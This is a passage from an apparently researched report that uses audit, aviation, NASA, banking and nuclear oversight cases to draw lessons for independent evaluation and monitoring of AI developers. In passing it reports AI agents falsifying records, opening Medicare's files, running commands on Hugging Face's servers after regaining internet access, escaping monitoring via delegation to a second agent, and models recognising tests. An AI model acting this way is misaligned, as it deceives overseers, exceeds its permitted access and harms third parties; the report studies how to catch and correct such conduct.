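Under the ordinary rules, 44.3% of readings were really over the limit, so auditors hid about two thirds of the violations. Under the new rules they hid about one in seven. (Both figures assume that auditors rarely reported a violation where there was none.)

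Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they also reported more violations under the new ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The same firm can be strict or lenient depending on who hires it and whether anyone checks its work, so an evaluator's good reputation may not be enough for an AI developer to rely on.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

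However, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The rise was small mainly because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many remained far over the limit. For one measure of water pollution, the average at some plants was 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations at those plants would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is large but would leave the average plant well over the limit.

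The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when it found a plant polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when it found one at more than 10 times the limit. Plants seem to have responded more to the likely penalty than to the limit itself.

The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

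### Four changes at once

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules worked, because all of them applied to every plant in the treatment group. If auditors had only been paid more, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. Plants could still have looked for lenient auditors if rechecks had been the only change. Random assignment alone would not have helped if the fee had still been too low to pay for real measurements.

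Some separate evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the ordinary rules stayed roughly flat. But the researchers did not randomize the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

Current proposals for AI copy only part of the package. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different developer after a set period.

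Such a fund would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. But Koivula and Tlaie do not propose paying for accuracy, and they mention checks on the assessors' work only in passing, by referring to the "four-eyes principle," under which a second person reviews each piece of work. The fund could go further by hiring a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests. Without rechecks, the Gujarat results provide little evidence about whether a common fund would make evaluators more honest.

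Rechecking is also harder in AI. A pollution limit is a number, and two people with the same equipment should get similar readings ten days apart. With a vaguer limit, two evaluators can honestly disagree, so a bonus for matching the second could reward the first for guessing. Rechecks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether staff followed OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

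Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, so the researchers could assign auditors at random and measure the average effect. AI has only a few leading developers and few evaluators able to examine them. A fund could still assign evaluators at random to projects within a developer, which would at least make it harder for the developer to choose a friendly evaluator for its riskiest model.

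The biggest difference between Gujarat and AI is that Gujarat's regulator could respond to an honest audit by cutting off a plant's electricity. About one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected at least once in the year before the experiment. An honest evaluation of an AI model, by contrast, usually goes to the developer and perhaps the public. The experiment is good evidence that better incentives produce more truthful reports, but much weaker evidence that truthful reports would change a developer's conduct if nobody with power acted on them.

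Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly to people who breathe the air and drink the water. They also warn that the two-year results may not last, because the people doing the rechecks could eventually collude with the auditors. A common fund for AI would face the same danger.

### Which auditors record more violations?

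Clothing and electronics brands also rely on paid auditors, who visit their suppliers' factories to look for child labor, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar abuses. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied what makes auditors record more or fewer violations. They used one of the world's largest auditing firms' records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. They compared audits of the same factory to control for permanent differences between factories, such as their industry. They also adjusted for the number of previous audits, since factories tend to fix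 problems between visits.

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The most highly trained auditor had taken one more course | 2% more |
| The team was all women, not all men | 6% more |
| The team had both men and women, not only men | 7% more |

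Teams with more years of experience also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Having an auditor with a graduate degree made no clear difference.

Payment by the factory had a much smaller effect here than the new rules had in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. The Gujarat researchers changed four rules and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. Short and colleagues examined payment separately and could count only the violations auditors recorded. If auditors paid by the brand also missed many violations, the 8% difference would understate how many each group missed.

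Factories also had less power over their auditors than plants in Gujarat did. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. This suggests that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays, although the study did not test the two separately. If so, Anthropic could reduce the pressure on an evaluator it pays by letting someone else choose the evaluator, even before a common fund exists.

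Inspectors recorded slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference could have been chance. Surprise was an important part of Gujarat's new rules, but the unannounced visits there were to check the auditors, who arranged their own visits with the plants in advance. A fund for AI evaluation might gain more from checking its evaluators without warning than from sending them to developers without warning.

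The result on returning auditors supports rotating them. Short and colleagues suggest that auditors who return to a factory tend to look for what they noticed last time and may grow friendly with its managers. Similarly, an AI evaluator who has always studied a developer's alignment tests may not think to ask about its network controls.

Still, the effect is only 4%, and learning how a developer's systems work takes much longer than learning the layout of a factory. METR and Redwood discovered only on their third visit that OpenAI's agents had falsified records. Replacing the whole team each time could easily do more harm than good. Keeping some experienced evaluators and adding at least one newcomer to each assessment would be better.

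Training is a cheaper way to improve audits. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation per audit than teams whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught practical skills such as spotting false payroll records. The equivalent for AI would be teaching evaluators to spot incomplete transcripts or a model that recognizes it is being tested. It is much less clear whether the results on men and women apply to AI. Those results may arise because factory workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to other women, which has little to do with reading a model's transcripts.

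Auditors in this industry use checklists of simple questions, such as whether an exit is blocked, and report to a brand that could lose its reputation if they miss something. AI developers have no close equivalent to the brand. A large customer could play a similar role by refusing to buy a model until an evaluator it chose had examined it.

### Inspectors on the manufacturer's staff

Some Boeing employees check aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. Congress required the FAA to run a program that lets manufacturers do some of the certification themselves. According to AirInsight, the Boeing employees who check that designs meet FAA requirements, called authorized representatives, have special permission to represent the agency's interests but still work for Boeing.

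In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it is not a neutral verdict, but it drew on an 18-month investigation.

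The committee found several cases in which authorized representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but the FAA did not hear about them. Boeing did not adequately change the design. The committee considered Boeing's failure to address these concerns a core contributing factor in the disaster.

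Boeing also had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. If the FAA had treated MCAS as a new function, the agency might have examined the software more closely and required pilots to train in simulators. That could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, CBS News reports. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said Boeing gave the FAA a huge amount of data but never pointed out that MCAS was new. He also said Boeing staff had agreed at an internal meeting in 2013 never to discuss MCAS outside the company.

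The Senate Commerce Committee was concerned that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who acted for the FAA under its delegation program. The FAA was still investigating this when the committee wrote its account. Such employees can have a conflict of interest even if no manager threatens them. The committee recounts how an engineer named Kucera had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass, which he said "would cross a line that should not be crossed."

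### The case for delegation

The FAA has sensible reasons to delegate. The engineers who design an aircraft know it far better than a government inspector can, and the agency would need many more specialists to do all the work itself. The practice is nearly universal in manufacturing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After the House report, the FAA welcomed the scrutiny but said that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs," according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Stephen Dickson, then the head of the FAA, had earlier rejected the claim that the system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

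The FAA's good safety record still counts in favor of delegation, because two crashes of one model do not show that delegation usually fails. But a good record is weaker evidence when a company can keep concerns to itself. Aircraft may have been safe because their designers did good work, and the reporting system may have had few serious tests before the 737 MAX.

The 2016 warning supports both defenders and critics of delegation. A Boeing employee raised concerns about MCAS two years before the first crash, as defenders would expect of an expert insider, but the information stayed with Boeing, whose product was in question. If every concern raised by an authorized representative had gone automatically to both Boeing and the FAA, Boeing could have kept the benefit of its experts' knowledge and the FAA could have avoided much of the danger.

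Having inspectors work for the regulator does not guarantee a good decision, because a regulator that wants to please a manufacturer can ignore its own inspectors as easily as the manufacturer's. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

An AI developer could learn from the case by sending its safety staff's serious concerns to management and an outside partner at the same time. Staff would not have to decide whether a problem was worth risking their careers to report, because the partner would receive the report anyway. The partner would need to protect trade secrets and would receive many false alarms, but a similar arrangement at Boeing would have alerted an outside partner to the MCAS problem in 2016.

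Developers have a similar incentive to describe a new ability as a modest extension of one they have already tested, because reaching a capability threshold brings extra safeguards. OpenAI acted against this incentive when it declared that Astra had met its Critical threshold. An outside evaluator could test such judgments by looking for abilities that a developer's documents mention only briefly.

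DeFazio said that the 737 MAX "was compliant and not safe," Good Morning America reports. An AI model can also be compliant but unsafe. The comparison works less well for enforcement. The FAA decides whether an aircraft may carry passengers, and it delegated oversight under that power. Safety staff at AI developers don't act for a licensing authority, so they have nowhere comparable to take their concerns. A crash is also impossible to hide, whereas OpenAI took about two months to learn that its agent had opened Medicare's files.

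### Safety staff who depend on the program

NASA had its own safety staff, but the programs they checked paid for much of their work. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and over 22 years managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

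The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam strike did. Engineers studying the strike wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers had decided the damage could wait until after landing. The engineers had little direct contact with the managers in charge, and safety staff, who could have spoken up for them, stayed silent.

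NASA's program managers "bought" safety services from the agency's centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it received. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that this let programs "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them." The safety staff also could not do their own detailed analysis. They could approve the program's work or argue against it in meetings where the program's staff nearly always knew more.

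One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters. He advised the program on safety and also ran a review of its safety for headquarters, so in effect he had to independently assess his own work. NASA's inspector general criticized this overlap in 2001, two years before the Columbia accident.

After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority and independence from NASA's programs. NASA created the office but gave it neither direct authority nor a separate source of money for safety work across the agency. Government auditors objected in 1990 that most of the money for safety staff at NASA's centers still came from the activities those staff oversaw. In 1999, another team found that the safety organization was not independent enough.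 A task force in 2002 proposed an independent safety body that would hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

Outside reviewers can also miss a problem, especially when a change takes years to cause harm. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group that Congress had created, reviewed NASA's decision to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor and found no unacceptable new risk. After several close calls, the 1999 team gave a much harsher account.

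### An independent technical authority

The board wanted NASA to take control of technical rules away from the people who had to launch on time. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Warwick reports. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's standards and decide what counted as an abnormal event. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would also verify that each shuttle was ready for launch, and only it could grant waivers, or permission to depart from a standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

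To show that this could work, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described three organizations with good records:

- **Naval Reactors** runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. It had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident.
- **SUBSAFE** is the Navy's program to prevent submarines from flooding, which began after the loss of USS Thresher in 1963. Program managers there cannot alter a safety requirement without approval from both the organization that owns it and the one that verifies compliance.
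- **The Aerospace Corporation** independently checks rockets for the Air Force from design to launch. The failure rate for those rockets was 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

Independent checking may not explain all of the fivefold difference between the two failure rates. Military and commercial rockets can differ in design, age and budget, and the board did not compare similar rockets with and without the checks. It also chose organizations that were already known for safety. A fairer test would include organizations that had an independent authority and still suffered serious accidents.

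The Navy's programs show that the organization in charge of the rules can be independent without being an outside partner. It can belong to the same institution as the people who run the ships, as long as those people don't control its money or decisions. An AI developer could do something similar by giving one team, separate from research and product development, the sole power to approve exceptions to the company's safety limits. The board could set the team's budget and appoint its head.

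OpenAI did the opposite when it put safety under the executive who also runs research. This is like a NASA program granting its own waivers, except that OpenAI's board can step in.

The idea would be harder to apply at an AI developer. NASA headquarters was under pressure to keep to schedules, but it had no shareholders and could fund safety from public money. A developer's board gets its money from the same business that wants to release the model, so moving the safety budget to the board reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

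A waiver is also easier to recognize when the standard is precise. NASA had detailed technical standards, so an engineer could usually tell when someone wanted to depart from one. If an AI developer's limit is vague, managers can interpret it generously without asking for an exception. An independent authority would therefore first have to rewrite vague limits as specific conditions, such as which tests must finish before a release and which results would stop it.

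## What happens in other industries when two overseers watch the same thing?

The Columbia board wanted a single independent authority to decide whether a shuttle met its safety standards. Many American banks instead answer to two supervisors, one state and one federal, who apply the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared how the two judged the same banks.

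### Two supervisors taking turns

A bank with a state charter has two supervisors, a state agency and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examiners from these agencies visit the bank, review its loans, meet its managers and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bad rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and hinder a merger or a new branch.

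Bank supervisors are usually hard to compare because banks have some choice over who supervises them. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal supervisor after its existing ones began to question its property appraisals and one of its riskier kinds of loan. If banks under a lenient supervisor fail more often, its leniency may be the cause, or weak banks may have sought it out.

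The Riegle Act, a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork, made a fairer comparison possible. It led state and federal supervisors to take turns examining state-chartered banks with good ratings, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The turns followed the calendar, and there is no reason for a bank's health to dip whenever federal examiners are due. The researchers could therefore compare state and federal examinations of the same bank, using 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010.

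| Measure | Average | Difference under the federal supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1.70 | 0.095 worse |
| Rating for management | 1.81 | 0.119 worse |
| Seriously overdue loans, as a share of all loans | 1.16% | 0.038 percentage points higher |
| Return on assets | 0.96% | 0.017 percentage points lower |
| Capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 16.1% | 0.066 percentage points higher |
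| Growth in lending | 2.96% | No clear difference |

The gap in overall ratings was small in absolute terms, but a bank's rating rarely changes, and the gap was about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. It was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion. Federal supervisors made 62% of downgrades, and state supervisors made 55% of upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse when federal examiners came and partly recovered when state examiners returned.

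Banks' finances also changed. Agarwal and colleagues think federal supervisors made banks admit to bad loans and hold more capital against losses, which reduced their reported profits. The changes were small, but a bank had only a year or so to respond before the other supervisor took over.

Some banks also prepared for the tougher federal examiners, with their reported expenses, profits and bad loans beginning to shift in the six months before a visit. If this made the banks look healthier, the ratings understate the true difference between the supervisors. An AI developer that alternated between a strict evaluator and a lenient one could prepare in the same way, or schedule its riskiest release for the lenient evaluator's turn.

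### Why the state supervisors were softer

Local jobs seem to be part of the explanation. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisor's ratings and the federal ones was about 50% wider. A state supervisor faces the local consequences of closing a bank, which are worst when people are already out of work, but a weak economy is also when banks most need a strict examiner.

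Skill mattered too. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The study found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job at one. State supervisors were stricter where more of their examiners later moved into finance, perhaps because those examiners were more capable.

State supervisors charge banks fees that rise with a bank's size, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. The states were softer on larger banks, which is consistent with the evidence on paid auditors. However, larger banks are also harder to understand and employ more local people, so the fees may not be the reason.

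These results suggest looking beyond money when judging an AI developer's partner. Even a government institute that takes no fees might be lenient with a developer if the developer matters to the national economy or if the institute's staff cannot follow the technical evidence it provides.

This leniency may have done harm. Banks failed more often in states where the gap was wider, and a bank whose own past gap was one standard deviation larger was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" (rated 4 or 5). The second result held after the researchers controlled for each bank's past ratings and for how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction, but it does not prove that lenient supervisors caused the trouble. The researchers also note that the best number of problem banks is not zero, since an economy needs banks to take some risks. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*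 claimed that inconsistent supervision "adversely impacts" regulation, but the published version says only that it "may" do so.

### Both at once, or one at a time?

Before state and federal supervisors began taking turns, both oversaw a bank in every period. The change is a rare chance to compare overlapping oversight with a cheaper substitute.

Agarwal and colleagues followed banks for two years before and after they began the rotation, and compared them with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Relative to the comparison group, the rotating banks' ratings improved by 0.081, and their reported share of seriously overdue loans fell by 0.151 percentage points. Their expenses also fell, which is some evidence that the new system reduced paperwork.

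The researchers interpret the better ratings as a sign of weaker supervision. This is plausible because it fits the difference they had already found between the two supervisors. But the banks may really have become healthier. Only banks with good ratings could join the rotation, so some may have joined during an unusually good period. The researchers matched banks on past ratings and size, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

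The result is also weaker evidence for having two overseers than it first appears. The researchers assume that the tougher supervisor's standards prevailed when both were present. If so, supervision weakened after the change because the federal examiners came half as often. A federal supervisor working alone every year might have done as well as the pair. The comparison supports keeping the strict overseer at every examination, but it doesn't show what the lenient one added.

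Taking turns also causes delay. Suppose only the strict examiner would notice a certain problem, and it begins at a random time. The problem would go unnoticed for six months on average if the strict examiner came every year, and for 12 months if they came every other year. The delay could matter more at an AI developer, which may release several models in that time.

### Two auditors and one opinion

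In a joint audit, two accounting firms examine a company's accounts and sign one opinion. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) uses a theoretical model to show that a joint audit by a big firm and a small one may produce worse evidence than an audit by the big firm alone. The firms shirk because each benefits from the other's work. A simple detection calculation, which suggests that the second firm should catch some of what the first misses, leaves out this shirking. When both firms are big, the evidence is as good as one big firm would gather alone.

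As a simplified example, suppose each piece of evidence reduces auditors' expected damages for a bad audit by 100. A big firm's first piece of evidence costs 10 to gather, its second 20, its third 30 and so on. A small firm is less efficient, so its costs rise by 20 each time. Each firm stops when the next piece would cost more than it saves.

| Who audits | What each firm saves per piece | Pieces of evidence |
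|---|---|---|
| One big firm | 100 | 10 |
| Two big firms sharing the damages | 50 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| One big and one small firm sharing the damages | 50 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| One big and one small firm, each liable in full | 100 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

When the firms share the damages equally, the big firm does half as much work as it would alone, and the small firm cannot make up the difference. The example assumes that the two firms never gather the same evidence. If they did, the joint audits would do worse.

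An AI developer's safety team and a small outside evaluator would be an unequal pair of this kind if they signed a single verdict and shared the blame for mistakes. The last row of the table suggests fixing this by having each publish its own verdict and take full responsibility for it. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and readers could tell which conclusions were METR's.

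### Denmark and France

Denmark required joint audits of all listed companies from 1930 to 2005, according to *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a briefing from the International Federation of Accountants. When the requirement ended, researchers could compare companies with two auditors to companies with one.

Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, studied listed Danish companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010. Companies with joint audits paid higher fees. The researchers measured audit quality by abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, and unusual ones can indicate that managers are manipulating profits. Joint audits made no statistically significant difference to abnormal accruals.

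On this evidence, Danish companies paid more for a second auditor and got no clear improvement. But abnormal accruals are a rough measure of audit quality, since an auditor can catch a serious error that has little effect on them. Denmark also has few listed companies, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The result on fees is less secure than the result on quality, because an earlier working paper by Lesage and colleagues found no significant link between joint audits and fees either. It concluded that both sides in the debate were mostly defending their own interests.

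The way Denmark ran its system may also have limited the benefit. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by the French audit regulator H2A, cites research by Olivier Marnet of the University of Southampton, who noted that Danish law had no specific rule on how the two auditors should share the work. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar gap when both assumed that a test network was offline. H2A oversees a joint audit system itself, so it has a reason to blame the Danish rules rather than joint audits in general.

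France has required joint audits of listed companies with consolidated accounts since 1984, and the evidence on their effects is mixed. One comparison with other European companies found similar levels of abnormal accruals. It also found signs that French companies were more likely to report profits just above a target, which can mean that an auditor let managers adjust the figures. Another comparison found that French companies paid higher fees but their audits carried less risk. France differs from its neighbors in many other ways, so neither comparison can isolate the effect of a second auditor.

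The most favorable result comes from Sweden, where some companies chose joint audits voluntarily. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* reports that Zerni and colleagues (2012) found a positive effect on audit quality there. Mazars is an accounting firm that could gain business from joint audits, though it acknowledges that studies of them disagree. Swedish companies that volunteered for a second auditor may also have been more careful to begin with. Similarly, if an AI developer invites an extra evaluator, good results may owe more to the developer's existing attitude than to the evaluator.

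### Peer reviewers and resident inspectors

American nuclear plants have two overseers with very different powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, licenses the plants, inspects them and can fine their owners. It assigns resident inspectors to each operating site and sends others from its regional offices. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an industry body that the companies running the plants founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a presidential commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence."

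The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programs for Congress, examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked together in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). GAO reported that INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. INPO's standards were broader and more demanding than the NRC's, but it had no legal power and relied on peer pressure and on plant operators sharing their experience.

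The two overseers could see some of each other's findings. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's report on their plant, check whether it broadly agreed with their own findings, and make sure the owner had told the NRC about every significant safety issue in it. But they could not keep a copy or use the report as a basis for regulatory action, so the NRC would need its own evidence to act on a serious fault the report revealed.

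| | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether the plant meets legal requirements | Whether the plant meets the industry's higher standards |
| Presence | Inspectors based at the site, plus visiting teams | Periodic evaluations |
| What it sees of the other's work | INPO's reports, at the plant or at INPO's offices | What the NRC makes public |
| What the public sees | Most inspection findings and safety notices | Almost nothing |
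| If the plant ignores a finding | Can order changes or fine the owner | Can apply peer pressure |

Later terms were somewhat more open. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO, NRC staff could observe several INPO evaluations a year, though regional staff would not normally observe one in their own region. The NRC could pursue an INPO finding on its own, but only for a significant safety problem that it had no other reasonable way to address. The agreement was not legally binding, so the NRC could depart from it whenever its duties required.

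Confidentiality probably helps INPO learn about mistakes, because operators can admit them without giving evidence to their regulator. AI developers could gain from a similar system in which staff from several companies reviewed one another's monitoring and shared warnings about new failures. Irregular's warning to OpenAI about its faulty tests shows how useful such warnings can be. But rival developers have more to gain from one another's secrets than electricity companies usually do.

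### When one overseer leaves it to the other

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But it found that the NRC had pulled back in a smaller way, deciding about 12 times over two years not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, NRC staff were drafting a notice about faulty pressure relief valve settings that could have made it harder to shut a reactor down safely. They dropped the notice after INPO issued its own warning.

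The NRC saved some work, and plant operators still received the warnings from INPO. But INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public did not learn that the NRC considered the problems important enough for a notice. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year at the time, so it held back roughly 6% of those it would otherwise have published. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same problem.

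By 2007, the NRC had accepted part of this advice. Under its agreement with INPO, a warning from INPO could be one factor in withholding a notice, but not the only reason. The NRC also stated that it intended to reduce inspections that duplicated INPO's work, where it judged this appropriate. In 1982, it had already cut back its special inspections of plant management because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations.

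This is a mild version of the shirking that Sagan warned about. Cutting duplicate inspections can be sensible if it frees inspectors for other work, but the regulator then depends on an evaluation that the industry controls. A government institute could be tempted to do the same with AI. If it stopped testing a risk because developers were already testing it, overlapping oversight would become concentrated oversight without anyone announcing the change.

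### Has it made reactors safer?

It is hard to tell whether having two overseers has made American nuclear plants safer. INPO evaluates every plant, so there are no plants without peer review to compare them with. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also expanded its resident inspector program and began rating plants' performance, according to the NRC's history. Any improvement since 1979 could come from the peer reviews, the resident inspectors, better equipment or the shock of the accident.

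NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors already knew about any significant safety problems in them. If so, INPO found little that the government had missed. But this is only limited evidence of what the second overseer adds, because the staff had an interest in presenting their own inspections as sufficient, and INPO may do more good by persuading operators to fix problems than by discovering them.

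After further problems with safety culture at the plants, the NRC became more intrusive, and by the late 1980s its relationship with operators was adversarial. This also counts against the idea that the agency simply relaxed once INPO existed. The same problems show that peer review did not keep every plant in good order.

*Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the most recent official account, describes American practice for review by other countries. Because the NRC and INPO prepared it together, it is useful for learning how the system works, but it is not an independent test of either overseer and does not settle the question. Researchers could learn more by comparing safety problems at each plant shortly before and after an INPO evaluation, though they would need access to the confidential reports.

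### Separate verdicts and shared findings

The three industries differ in how independent their overseers are and in what each overseer can do alone.

| | Bank supervision | Joint audits | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the overseers independent of the company? | Yes, though states charge fees and care about local jobs | Only partly, because the company pays both | The NRC is; INPO belongs to the industry |
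| Can each act alone? | Yes, during its turn | Each can refuse to sign, but they issue one opinion | The NRC can; INPO can only persuade |
| Do they share findings? | Yes, they exchange examination results | Yes, they rely on each other's work | INPO's reports are available to the NRC with restrictions |
| Does the second overseer help? | Supervision was probably tougher with both than in rotation | No clear gain in Denmark; mixed results in France | Unknown |

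The bank study is the best evidence for overlapping oversight, because the supervisors judged the same banks by the same rules and each could lower a rating without the other's consent. The Danish results are the clearest case of overlap adding cost without a measurable gain. In Denmark, the two auditors issued one opinion, which made it harder to tell who had done good work. The comparison is only suggestive, since bank supervision and auditing differ in many other ways, but it fits the prediction that overseers work harder when each is responsible for a separate verdict.

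Separate authority can also cause trouble if the overseers fight over it. Washington Mutual, a bank with about $300 billion in assets, had two federal supervisors when it failed in 2008. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on the supervisors' inconsistent oversight, which delayed corrective action.

Sharing findings also has a drawback, because an overseer who has read a colleague's conclusion may look less carefully. An AI developer could have its own team and its partner each record a verdict before seeing the other's, then exchange all their evidence. The developer would also need a rule about who can clear a finding. State supervisors could raise a rating that federal examiners had just lowered, and a developer's own team could similarly clear a partner's objection at the next review. Requiring the overseer who raised a problem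 to confirm that the developer has fixed it would prevent this.

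## Who can make a developer act on a finding?

In March 2026 METR found a bug in Anthropic's monitoring. When one AI agent passed part of its work to another, the monitors did not cover the second agent. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. METR could not order the repair, but it didn't need to, because Anthropic agreed that the bug mattered.

A finding is harder to deal with when the developer disputes it. An evaluator who can read every log may have no way to stop a training run, and a board committee with the power to stop a release may never hear about the problem. The finding has to reach someone who has authority, believes it and is willing to act. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, and advised that the test did not have to stop.

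### Four places to take a finding

Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to handle a serious finding from an embedded assessment. The simplest has no formal procedure. The evaluator tells the developer, which responds through its usual channels. Developers will accept this easily, but an evaluator who thinks the response is inadequate has no way to escalate the finding.

The evaluator could instead report to a senior employee who is formally accountable for the response, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This prevents the finding from staying with the team being criticized. However, the senior employee may also have reasons to play down bad news, or may lack the standing to insist on an expensive fix.

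Serious or unresolved findings could go to a body that oversees management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body is useful only if it is independent and can compel action. The developer and evaluator also have to agree on what counts as serious. After a visit ends, the evaluator may not learn whether anyone fixed the problem until the next visit.

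The last option is a government body, which may be able to investigate and impose a remedy when the developer refuses to act. But developers could be less willing to host evaluators voluntarily if the evaluators might report to a government. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a senior employee and the board, and adding a government body later for exceptional cases.

That order gives the developer a chance to fix the problem at each stage, but each stage needs a deadline. If the team, the senior employee and the board each took two weeks, a finding would reach the government after six weeks. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers three days after they regained access to the internet, so an evaluator should be able to skip stages in an emergency.

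### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

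On safety and security, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore decide that a limit is too weak, which an auditor who only checks compliance cannot do. The California agreement also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

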